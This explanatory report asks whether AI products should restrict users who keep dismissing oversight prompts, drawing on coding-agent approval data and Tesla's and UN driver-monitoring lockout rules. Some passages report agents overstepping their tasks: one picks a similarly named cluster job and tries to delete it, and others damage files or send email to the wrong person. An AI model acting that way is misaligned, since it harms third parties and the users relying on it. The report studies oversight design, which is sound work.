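# Should AI products restrict users who repeatedly ignore oversight prompts?

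## What would it mean to restrict users who ignore oversight prompts?

An oversight prompt asks the user to check, approve or watch something an automated system is doing. Coding assistants show these prompts before they run a command, chatbots print them under their answers, and cars with driver assistance sound them when the driver looks away. People often close, approve or ignore a prompt without doing the check it asks for, which this report calls a dismissal. Some carmakers temporarily disable driver assistance after repeated dismissals. Whether makers of AI products should do the same is a question about human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated systems.

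Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move her company's customer records to a new database. The agent, a program built on a language model, edits files and runs commands by itself, but it asks for her approval before each command. She reads the first dozen requests closely. By mid-afternoon she has approved ninety-nine, all of them harmless, and she approves the hundredth after half a second, too fast to have read it. The product records the click and its timing. Its maker could let the command run or have the product hold it back. The maker could also restrict the developer, for example by suspending her access to the agent until the next day.

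Fewer developers now face a prompt for every command. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, its widely used coding agent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second model reviews each command in the user's place. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems, as in the developer's case here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes action-by-action oversight as already under strain and points towards a mix of oversight tools that operators choose based on the length and stakes of the task. If the remaining prompts are mostly the consequential ones, each dismissal will matter more than it does now.

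### Three kinds of prompt

A prompt to approve an action stops the system until someone answers. The product records what was on the screen, what the user clicked and how long she took. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents rely heavily on these prompts, and that the only alternative they offer is often an automated reviewer that the user has little control over.

A prompt to verify an output usually doesn't stop the user from continuing. Chatbot providers state that their systems can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information. A lawyer who pastes a chatbot's citation into a brief without looking it up has ignored that notice, but the provider has almost no way of knowing, because she would have looked it up in a law library's database rather than in the chatbot. Providers therefore have little basis for restricting users who ignore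 these prompts unless the check happens inside the product's own interface.

A prompt to keep watching requires sustained attention. The agent in OpenAI's web browser pauses on sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. Driver-assistance systems require this attention throughout a drive. The product needs a sensor to detect when the user stops paying attention, for example by looking away from the road or taking both hands off the wheel, and sensors make mistakes. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, studied drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, about half of the attention warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

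### The parts of an escalating restriction

An escalating restriction is a series of limits on a user's access that get stricter as the user dismisses more oversight prompts. Suppose the maker of the developer's coding agent adopts one. The table lists its six parts, with invented rules.

| Part | Rule in the invented scheme |
|---|---|
| Signal | The user approves a command that can delete or overwrite data less than two seconds after it appears |
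| Count | Each such approval adds one strike to the user's account |
| Threshold | The third strike triggers the first restriction, the fifth strike the second |
| Restriction | First, the agent runs no data-changing commands for the rest of the session; later, the user loses the agent for three days |
| Route back | All strikes expire once seven days pass without a new one |
| Appeal | The user can contest a strike, and an employee examines the log |

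A strike is one recorded lapse that counts towards a restriction. The milder penalty in the table is a lockout, in which the user loses a feature for a short fixed time or for the rest of a session or drive. The harsher one is a suspension, which follows several strikes and lasts for days or longer.

The developer gets her first strike on Monday, for her hundredth command, and another on Tuesday. On Thursday she gets a third for approving a command within a second, and the agent stops running anything that changes data. She appeals because she had written that command herself ten minutes earlier and asked the agent to run it, so she didn't need to read it again. On Friday an employee finds her message in the log and removes the strike. Thursday's strike was a false strike, meaning one given to a user who was paying attention or had a good reason. The lockout ended with Thursday's session,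 so the appeal comes too late to help with that day's work, but it does lower her count to two, and that count expires the following Tuesday.

Most of the difficulty lies in telling whether a user is ignoring the prompts. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, a proposal for agents that earn their independence skill by skill, point out that a low rate of corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Speed is ambiguous in the same way, as Thursday's strike showed. A product can get more direct evidence by planting a test prompt, a harmless one made to look dangerous, and recording whether the user notices. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which an organisation plants known errors in an agent's output and gives a reviewer who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that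 such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the data in performance reviews, and that it is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. For example, a developer who learns of the two-second rule can wait three seconds and click, which would be a workaround, a way of carrying on that satisfies or avoids a safeguard without the oversight it is meant to ensure.

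The count also raises the question of whose lapses to include. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual, describes a real scheme with most of these parts, though the scheme counts lapses by any driver of the car and the section mentions no appeal.

### Restricting a person and blocking an action

The product could have stopped the hundredth command and left the developer's access alone. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the reviewing model blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path, and the session continues. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product stops the agent and turns to the user. These limits are based on the agent's conduct, not the user's. Weber and Taneja's framework also restricts the agent,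 lowering its level of independence on a skill when its error rate climbs.

Some responses to an inattentive user also work by blocking an action. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, had a "watch mode" for certain sites that paused the agent when the user became inactive, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported. The pause applied to what the agent was doing at that moment.

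Restricting a user affects more than the action that prompted the restriction. In the hypothetical scheme, the developer lost access to every data-changing command for the session, including those she would have read carefully. To do this, the product must keep a record of her behavior and act on it later, when it may be hard to establish the facts of the original lapse. Blocking one command requires only a judgement about that command, with no user history. But it doesn't change the user's habits, which is why someone might want to restrict the user as well.

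Inattention also differs from misuse. AI companies ban accounts for seeking forbidden content, such as help with a crime. The developer wanted an ordinary database migration, and her fault was failing to catch an error she hadn't made. OpenAI's 2025 system card (a published safety assessment) for o3 Operator, an agent that used a web browser, treated harmful user requests and the model's own mistakes as separate risks, and listed confirmations and watch mode among the remedies for mistakes. A ban can work by keeping a person out for good, but a restriction for inattention works only if the user comes back and reads the prompts.

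### The case for and the case against

The case for restriction begins with the fact that reading a prompt takes time and clicking through it carries no penalty, so users start approving out of habit. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. If a company relies on the user as a safeguard and its own logs suggest that she has stopped reading, it has reason to think the safeguard is gone. The harm also often falls on other people. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The customers whose records the developer is moving never agreed to depend on her attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of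 agents damaging files, identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. On this argument, a user who enjoys the convenience of an agent owes others some vigilance, and a company may fairly suspend her access for a while if she stops paying attention.

Opponents can answer that the prompts are at fault. Most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 file-damage reports. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. Mitchell and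 colleagues argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools they would need for it. Penalising someone for skipping a prompt she could not have used may teach her only to pause before clicking. More prompts could make matters worse. In the simulations of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a policy that sends more decisions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than one that sends fewer. Users can also leave or evade the prompts. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, because clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Others will resent paying for what they cannot use, like the suspended Tesla driver in InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days*, whose monthly subscription charges continued. If restrictions push people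 towards a product with no prompts, there will be less oversight than before.

### Why the evidence comes from cars and hospitals

Much of this disagreement is about how people behave, and most of the relevant evidence comes from cars and hospitals. Carmakers and hospitals have both used automated prompts for years and have tried making them harder to ignore, which let researchers study how people responded.

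Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. IIHS finds no evidence that it makes driving safer and warns that it can make drivers' attention more likely to wander. The car therefore helps cause the lapses its prompts are meant to catch, much as ninety-nine harmless commands helped cause the developer's lapse. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets out safeguard criteria that call for escalating reminders and, if the driver still does not respond, a lockout for the rest of the drive.

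In hospitals, the prompts are alerts that appear when a clinician orders a drug or a scan. A clinician can override a soft stop alone, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order or lets it proceed only with a third party's agreement; *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. Hospitals track the override rate, the share of alerts that users override, but a high rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless. An override is justified when the user has a good reason for it, as when a doctor prescribes a drug despite an interaction warning because the patient has taken the combination safely for years. Clinicians also develop alert fatigue, which means they respond less to alerts after receiving many, most of them unimportant. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital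 Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, information systems staff and members of governance groups acknowledged that their records system had too many interrupting alerts, and the process for evaluating existing alerts led to few changes or retirements. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that stricter alerts also carry a risk, since one near-hard stop caused clinically important delays to treatment.

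The main difference between the two settings is that cars restrict the person, while hospital hard stops usually block the order. A driver who ignores the warnings loses the feature for the miles ahead, even if she starts paying attention, but a doctor whose order is blocked can write the next one as before. Car studies therefore bear more directly on how losing access affects people, and hospital studies on what happens when a prompt becomes difficult to pass. The restriction being considered for the developer would take away her access, as it does the driver's, but her task looks more like the doctor's because she must judge a particular action and may have information the software lacks.

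## How do people treat oversight prompts in AI products today?

Users of Claude Code approve almost every command the agent asks to run. By Anthropic's count in August 2026, they approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier count. They rejected plans far more often, turning down 39% of those the agent showed them for upcoming work.

Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To learn whether people were reading the commands, Anthropic had to show them one they should refuse.

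### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

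Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier had allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

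The setting could have made the human figure too high or too low. Testers weren't working on their own code and lost nothing by approving a bad command, so they may have clicked through prompts they would have heeded at work. But people often take more care when they know someone is grading them. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session can explain at most the 12-point fall. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

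Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the study whether a few people read everything or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. A product that restricted anyone who missed three test prompts in a row would restrict 86% of users if the same people always miss, and about 64% if each user has an independent 13.6% chance of noticing each prompt. Since most users would be restricted either way, such a scheme is workable only if the prospect of losing access changes how people read, which the experiment didn't test.

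Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Actions that the user had not explicitly requested caused harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. Still, the 6.3% rate suggests that manual approval lets some serious mistakes through on real projects too.

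### Rare threats and common ones

People catch far more when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They probably allowed some of these by choice rather than through inattention, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

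scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports data from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players made 409,000 decisions and missed about a third of the threats. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of commands that overstepped the task, such as one that reads a file of cloud credentials. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", a routine-looking command. They approved it 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. Players also blocked one harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time, and this would have slowed the agent down.

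| Study | Who decided | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers in a coding study | One per session | 86.4% |
| Yan | Adults outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a public game | About 34% of commands | About one in three |

These studies differ in their instructions, stakes and commands, so the gap can't be attributed to rarity alone. But the players, who knew they were looking for threats, recognised most of them, so it is unlikely that Anthropic's testers missed 86% mainly because they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Ordinary work resembles the testers' session more than the game, because most of an agent's commands are harmless and nobody has warned the developer that a dangerous one is coming.

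### Why people stop reading

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Permission prompts can easily cause it because they look alike, are nearly always harmless, and let the work continue once the user clicks "approve". After enough repetitions, the user responds to the familiar box without taking in the command. The habit can also outlast a session. Testers who had used coding agents before may have brought it with them, which could be one reason so many missed a dangerous command early on.

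Some users skip prompts deliberately because reading them seems to take more time than it's worth. If one command in 500 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes ten seconds, a user spends about 83 minutes reading for each dangerous command she encounters. Preventing the deletion of a single database would justify that time, but on most days she would find nothing dangerous.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One participant knew about their lapses in oversight and described them as a matter of discipline, not awareness. Another said that on busy days they might not notice the lapse. A penalty gives the first user a reason to read, but it can help the second only if it also makes the lapse visible.

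Developers report being more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment were. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That would be a sensible way to ration attention, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

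Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review agent actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who hadn't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, it gives little support to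 the idea that products could fix the problem by telling users what might go wrong.

People who are careless about prompts can be careful in other parts of their work. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote still often approved some type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A product that restricted people for dismissing prompts would therefore restrict many who check the finished code carefully.

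### Plans and single commands

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for single commands. They may reject a plan that isn't dangerous because they want it changed, and asking for changes is easy before the agent has done the work. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often people caught a serious mistake, but it does show that many of them engage with at least some of what the agent asks them to approve.

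Approving a plan and approving a command also require different kinds of judgement. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, and she knows better than anyone whether the agent has understood it. To judge a command, she has to know what a line of code will do on a particular machine, and she may not be able to tell from reading it. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly intervened over the kind of problem a user can spot in a plan. 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

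In the same survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of the changes to a file) were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Careful people may simply do both, but a prompt that shows something concrete to examine may also account for part of the difference.

### Checking answers and finished work

Surveys suggest that most people don't routinely check what an AI system has written. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, cites two. In an EY survey, fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees trusted the output without checking it. These broad questions cover everything from birthday messages to contracts, and many outputs don't need to be checked.

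Conversation records are consistent with this. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares ordinary conversations with those in which Claude produces an artifact, such as a document or a piece of code. When there was an artifact, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. These differences are small, and the records don't include checks that users make outside the conversation, such as running the code.

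Dissanayake and colleagues observed how people check an agent's code by giving 36 participants with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or writing further tests. They missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Some misses therefore reflect a lack of skill, which restricting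 users for inattention wouldn't fix.

Studies of legal and medical questions show more about how people check AI answers than how often they do. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts about AI-generated legal advice. In about 30 posts (19.6%), the user had asked an AI system a question and then asked Reddit for a second opinion on the answer. Other users compared answers from several chatbots, which may not help if the chatbots share an error. People who post on Reddit have already decided to ask someone, so the 19.6% doesn't show how often others verify legal advice or look up a citation. A study cited in *Calibrated Trust* found that users perceive language models as less reliable than search engines for health questions, but a user can distrust an answer and still not check it.

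### Reminders and warnings

A general reminder did little in the programming study. Participants were told in the introductory instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee correct code, but most silent defects still got through. The notice resembles the standing disclaimer under a chatbot's answers, which applies equally to every answer and so gives users no reason to check any particular one.

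A visible failure had more effect, but the effect didn't last. Some tasks contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, although the difference held after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. A lockout would also be a conspicuous sign that something had gone wrong. If its effect faded as quickly, a user might read prompts closely when she returned, then click through them again after a few harmless ones.

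Feedback on people's own results looks more promising. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain. Participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

Warnings about a specific output can lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants made decisions with the help of a language model, and some saw an indication of the model's uncertainty. Those who saw it for the answer as a whole reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Those who saw it for relations within the answer clicked links for 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the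 right ones. Participants who saw no indication, or one for each token (a word or fragment of a word), didn't check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. Even in the first two groups, participants often skipped these checks when the answer was wrong. The first group reported no search for about half of the wrong answers, and the second clicked no links for 80%.

*MUSE* (2026) reports a larger effect in data analysis. Participants succeeded at 90% of tasks in two conditions that warned them about specific mistakes the agent might have made, and at 50% in a condition without such warnings. Other differences between the conditions may explain part of the gap. Users paid less attention to warnings about how the agent had interpreted the data's structure, even though unverified assumptions about that structure were the agents' most common mistake.

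### What products do when the user stops paying attention

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early version of watch mode in Operator, the company's browser-using agent. On sites such as email services, where a mistake could expose private information, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task as soon as she came back. Watch mode could not detect whether a user who stayed was following what the agent did.

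Operator also asked for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests, it made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced this risk by about 90%. In a separate test, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. But confirmations prevent mistakes only if users read them, so most of that protection would have disappeared if Operator's users had answered as Anthropic's testers did.

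OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which kept watch mode until the company withdrew the product. A cloud browser now handles such tasks. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it keeps working after the user leaves the conversation or closes her computer. It stops when it needs information or a sign-in, and before actions that would be hard to reverse or would commit her to something, such as a payment. The user therefore no longer has to watch the whole task, but the few remaining prompts matter more.

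Users can reduce the number of prompts further. The cloud browser asks before it visits a new website, but the user can let ChatGPT review the address instead or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app also asks about new sites unless the user chooses a more permissive setting, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

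Neither these help pages nor Anthropic's accounts of auto mode describe a penalty for users who repeatedly dismiss prompts, such as the escalating restriction imagined for the developer. OpenAI's pauses end when the user returns or answers, and Anthropic responded to inattentive approval by handing most of the reviewing to a classifier.

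## How do driver-monitoring lockouts work, and who requires them?

Some carmakers take partial driving automation away from drivers who ignore its prompts. This feature keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such a restriction for its agents.

### How a car infers attention

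Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car can tell what its driver is thinking. Carmakers instead infer attention from what the driver's hands and eyes are doing.

The 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied used a sensor for steering torque, the turning force on the wheel. The sensor detects a hand only if it turns the wheel slightly, and it can't distinguish a hand from a knee. The 14 drivers in the study, who each had the car for a month, used a knee or another body part to stop 126 alerts. According to Tesla's manual, the 2012–2020 Model S, which also relies on steering force, counts a turn signal or a press of a scroll button as proof of hands on the wheel. None of these inputs shows where the driver is looking.

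Sixteen alert sequences in the study ended in a lockout, and the driver's hands were visible on video in nine of them. In eight of those nine, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first alert appeared, so the first alert was a poor sign that a driver had let go. The lockouts may still have been justified, because the drivers didn't respond to the later alerts.

Other carmakers put a touch sensor in the steering wheel. It detects a resting hand even when the driver applies no turning force, but it can't detect that she is reading a phone in her other hand.

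Cameras that track the eyes or head come closest to measuring attention, if they have a clear view. Notebookcheck reported that when Tesla made the cabin camera its main monitor in 2024, the car still switched to monitoring steering torque if the driver wore sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat. According to Tesla's current Model 3 manual, the camera works even with sunglasses. If it can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the wheel.

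IIHS engineers tested 14 systems by covering the camera lens, hiding the driver's face, and having the driver look down and let go of the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. No system responded correctly every time. Ford's alerted at once when the engineers covered the lens or the face but didn't detect that the driver's hands were occupied. BMW's didn't react to a covered lens or face, though it did detect when the driver let go of the wheel.

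According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for driver-assistance systems, monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", as when a driver looks at the road while thinking about something else. Similarly, a coding agent that times how long a prompt stays on the screen can't directly assess whether the user is thinking about it.

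### From a silent alert to a lockout

Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, had four alert stages in the 2020 Model 3. In the first, which was silent, a small icon of two grey hands on a steering wheel appeared at the bottom of the central touchscreen with the instruction "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel", and a blue light flashed at the top of the display. The car has no other screen, so a driver looking elsewhere could easily miss the alert. This stage lasted up to about 15 seconds, and 98% of the 3,858 alerts that Mueller and colleagues recorded ended at this stage.

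If the driver did nothing, the hands in the icon turned red, the light flashed faster and the car sounded one short tone. This second stage averaged three seconds and could last about ten. In the third stage the car sounded two short tones, then moved quickly to the fourth. No sequence in the study ended at the third stage.

In the fourth stage, a large icon of red hands appeared in the centre of the display, the tone became continuous and the car began to slow down. The display also showed a message that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was unavailable for the rest of the drive and that the driver had to steer by hand. If she tried to switch Autosteer back on, the message appeared again.

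The order of the alerts varied. Autopilot adjusts its timing to the driver's behavior and the road, and in three sequences the car went straight from the silent alert to the continuous tone. The longest escalated sequence took about 38 seconds.

Designers start with a mild alert because it annoys drivers less and is less likely to startle them into swerving or braking hard. Adding sound to a visual alert makes a response more likely, especially from someone who isn't looking at the screen. The slowdown makes any collision less severe and puts pressure on a driver who is deliberately ignoring the alerts. A lockout may also protect people who are prone to misusing the system.

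The sequence escalates only when the driver doesn't respond. If the car uses a torque sensor, a driver can clear every alert by nudging the wheel without looking up from her phone, and she never reaches the lockout. The developer in the earlier example clicks "approve" within half a second every time, so a direct copy of the 2020 scheme would never have restricted her. To catch her, a product would have to assess the quality of her response, which is harder than detecting that there was none.

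### Tesla's suspension

A lockout ends with the drive, so Tesla added a longer penalty for drivers who keep getting locked out. It first applied this penalty to people testing Full Self-Driving, its more capable system, which also handles city streets. InsideEVs reported a software update under which five forced disengagements led to a two-week suspension.

Tesla extended suspensions to Autopilot through a recall. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. More than two years later, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions about driver misuse and Tesla's proposed software changes. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that the company didn't agree with the agency's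 analysis but voluntarily recalled 2,031,220 cars to resolve the investigation.

Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update in December 2023. In its recall report, the company promised more prominent alerts, extra checks on whether drivers were paying attention and "eventual suspension" for those who repeatedly failed to do so. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, Tesla would suspend Autopilot for a week after three or five "strikeouts", depending on whether a cabin camera was available. A strikeout was a forced disengagement after three strikes. A driver could get a strike for an escalated alert or frequent warnings, although other conditions might also have to apply.

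NHTSA sent the letter because it had opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It opened the inquiry partly because cars with the update were still crashing. Its testers had also covered the cabin camera, compared cars with and without the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

Tesla has since made strikeouts easier to clear. Before May 2024, drivers kept their strikeouts until a major Full Self-Driving update reset everyone's count, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days*. Starting that month, Tesla forgave one strikeout for every seven days without a new one. In September 2025, Tesla North reported that Tesla had cut this period to three and a half days, citing the owner's manual for software version 2025.32.

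Accounts differ on how the 2025 change affected suspensions. Tesla North described Full Self-Driving as disabled "until the strikes expire", which would make a suspension shorter whenever strikes expired sooner. The InsideEVs story about the suspended driver who kept paying his subscription reported a five-day suspension. According to Tesla's manual, one strikeout takes three and a half days to clear, but the suspension itself still lasts a week. The driver may have been counting only the days he had left.

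Under the current rules in Tesla's manuals, the company suspends Autosteer and Full Self-Driving for a week after five strikeouts on the same car, or three on the 2012–2020 Model S, which has no camera monitoring. The manual for the Dutch market sets the same five-strikeout limit, one-week suspension and forgiveness period. During a suspension, the driver keeps all active safety features and adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance. On the newer Model S in the US, the driver also loses automatic parking.

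Drivers can see in a menu how many strikeouts they have left. Taking over from the system voluntarily doesn't count against them, so a driver isn't penalized for correctly braking when the car misjudges a junction.

The shorter forgiveness period makes the scheme much more lenient. Suppose a driver gets a strikeout every five days. Under the seven-day rule, no strikeout would have expired before the next one, and Tesla would have suspended her 20 days after the first. Under the current rule, each strikeout expires before the next, so her count never rises above one, and she could lose the feature for the rest of a drive about six times a month without being suspended.

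### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, which entered into force in September 2024, sets conditions that carmakers must meet to get vehicles with partial automation approved in countries that apply the rule. It requires carmakers to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, but places no requirements on drivers themselves.

Suppose a driver travelling above 10 km/h looks down at her phone and keeps looking at it. Within five seconds, the car must prompt her to look at the road. Within another three seconds it must intensify the prompt with sound or vibration, and within five more it must signal her to take control immediately. If she still doesn't respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop within ten seconds of the intensified prompt, which is at most 18 seconds after she looked away.

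The limits are looser for a driver who takes her hands off the wheel but watches the road. The first request must come within five seconds, or within ten if the car can confirm that she isn't looking away. The car then has ten seconds to add sound or vibration and another ten to begin the stop, so the stop may begin as late as 25 to 30 seconds after she lets go. Carmakers can act earlier or skip stages.

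To count as attentive again, the driver must look for at least 200 milliseconds at an area relevant to driving, which doesn't include the dashboard. Because that is so brief, carmakers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, such as requiring them to look back for longer.

Under paragraph 5.5.4.2.8.1, carmakers must prevent a driver who shows prolonged insufficient engagement from activating the system for the rest of the run cycle, the period between starting the car and switching it off. This is mandatory at least when her inattention has triggered more than one emergency stop procedure. A driver could therefore ignore every warning, let the car begin to stop itself, and switch the system back on once before the rule requires a lockout. Tesla's scheme is stricter, since a driver who ignores one sequence of warnings loses access for the rest of the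 drive.

Governments are still revising the regulation. One set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, six months after the UN notified the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). In June 2026, the committee responsible adopted a further package, the 02 series (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). If the same six-month period applies, that package can't become binding before late December 2026.

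The new package covers cars that start manoeuvres by themselves away from highways, and periods when the car doesn't ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel. It also strengthens the monitoring of disengaged drivers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), whose summary mentions no change to the run-cycle lockout. A separate 2026 proposal would let cars approved under the previous series omit hands-on requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the car can detect less about their attention from their hands and has to rely more on the camera.

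Some governments were uneasy about the pace of change. At the January 2026 session of the UN working party, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the extra hands-off driving might bring these systems too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and wasn't meant to correct safety failings. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

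### China's GB 47955-2026

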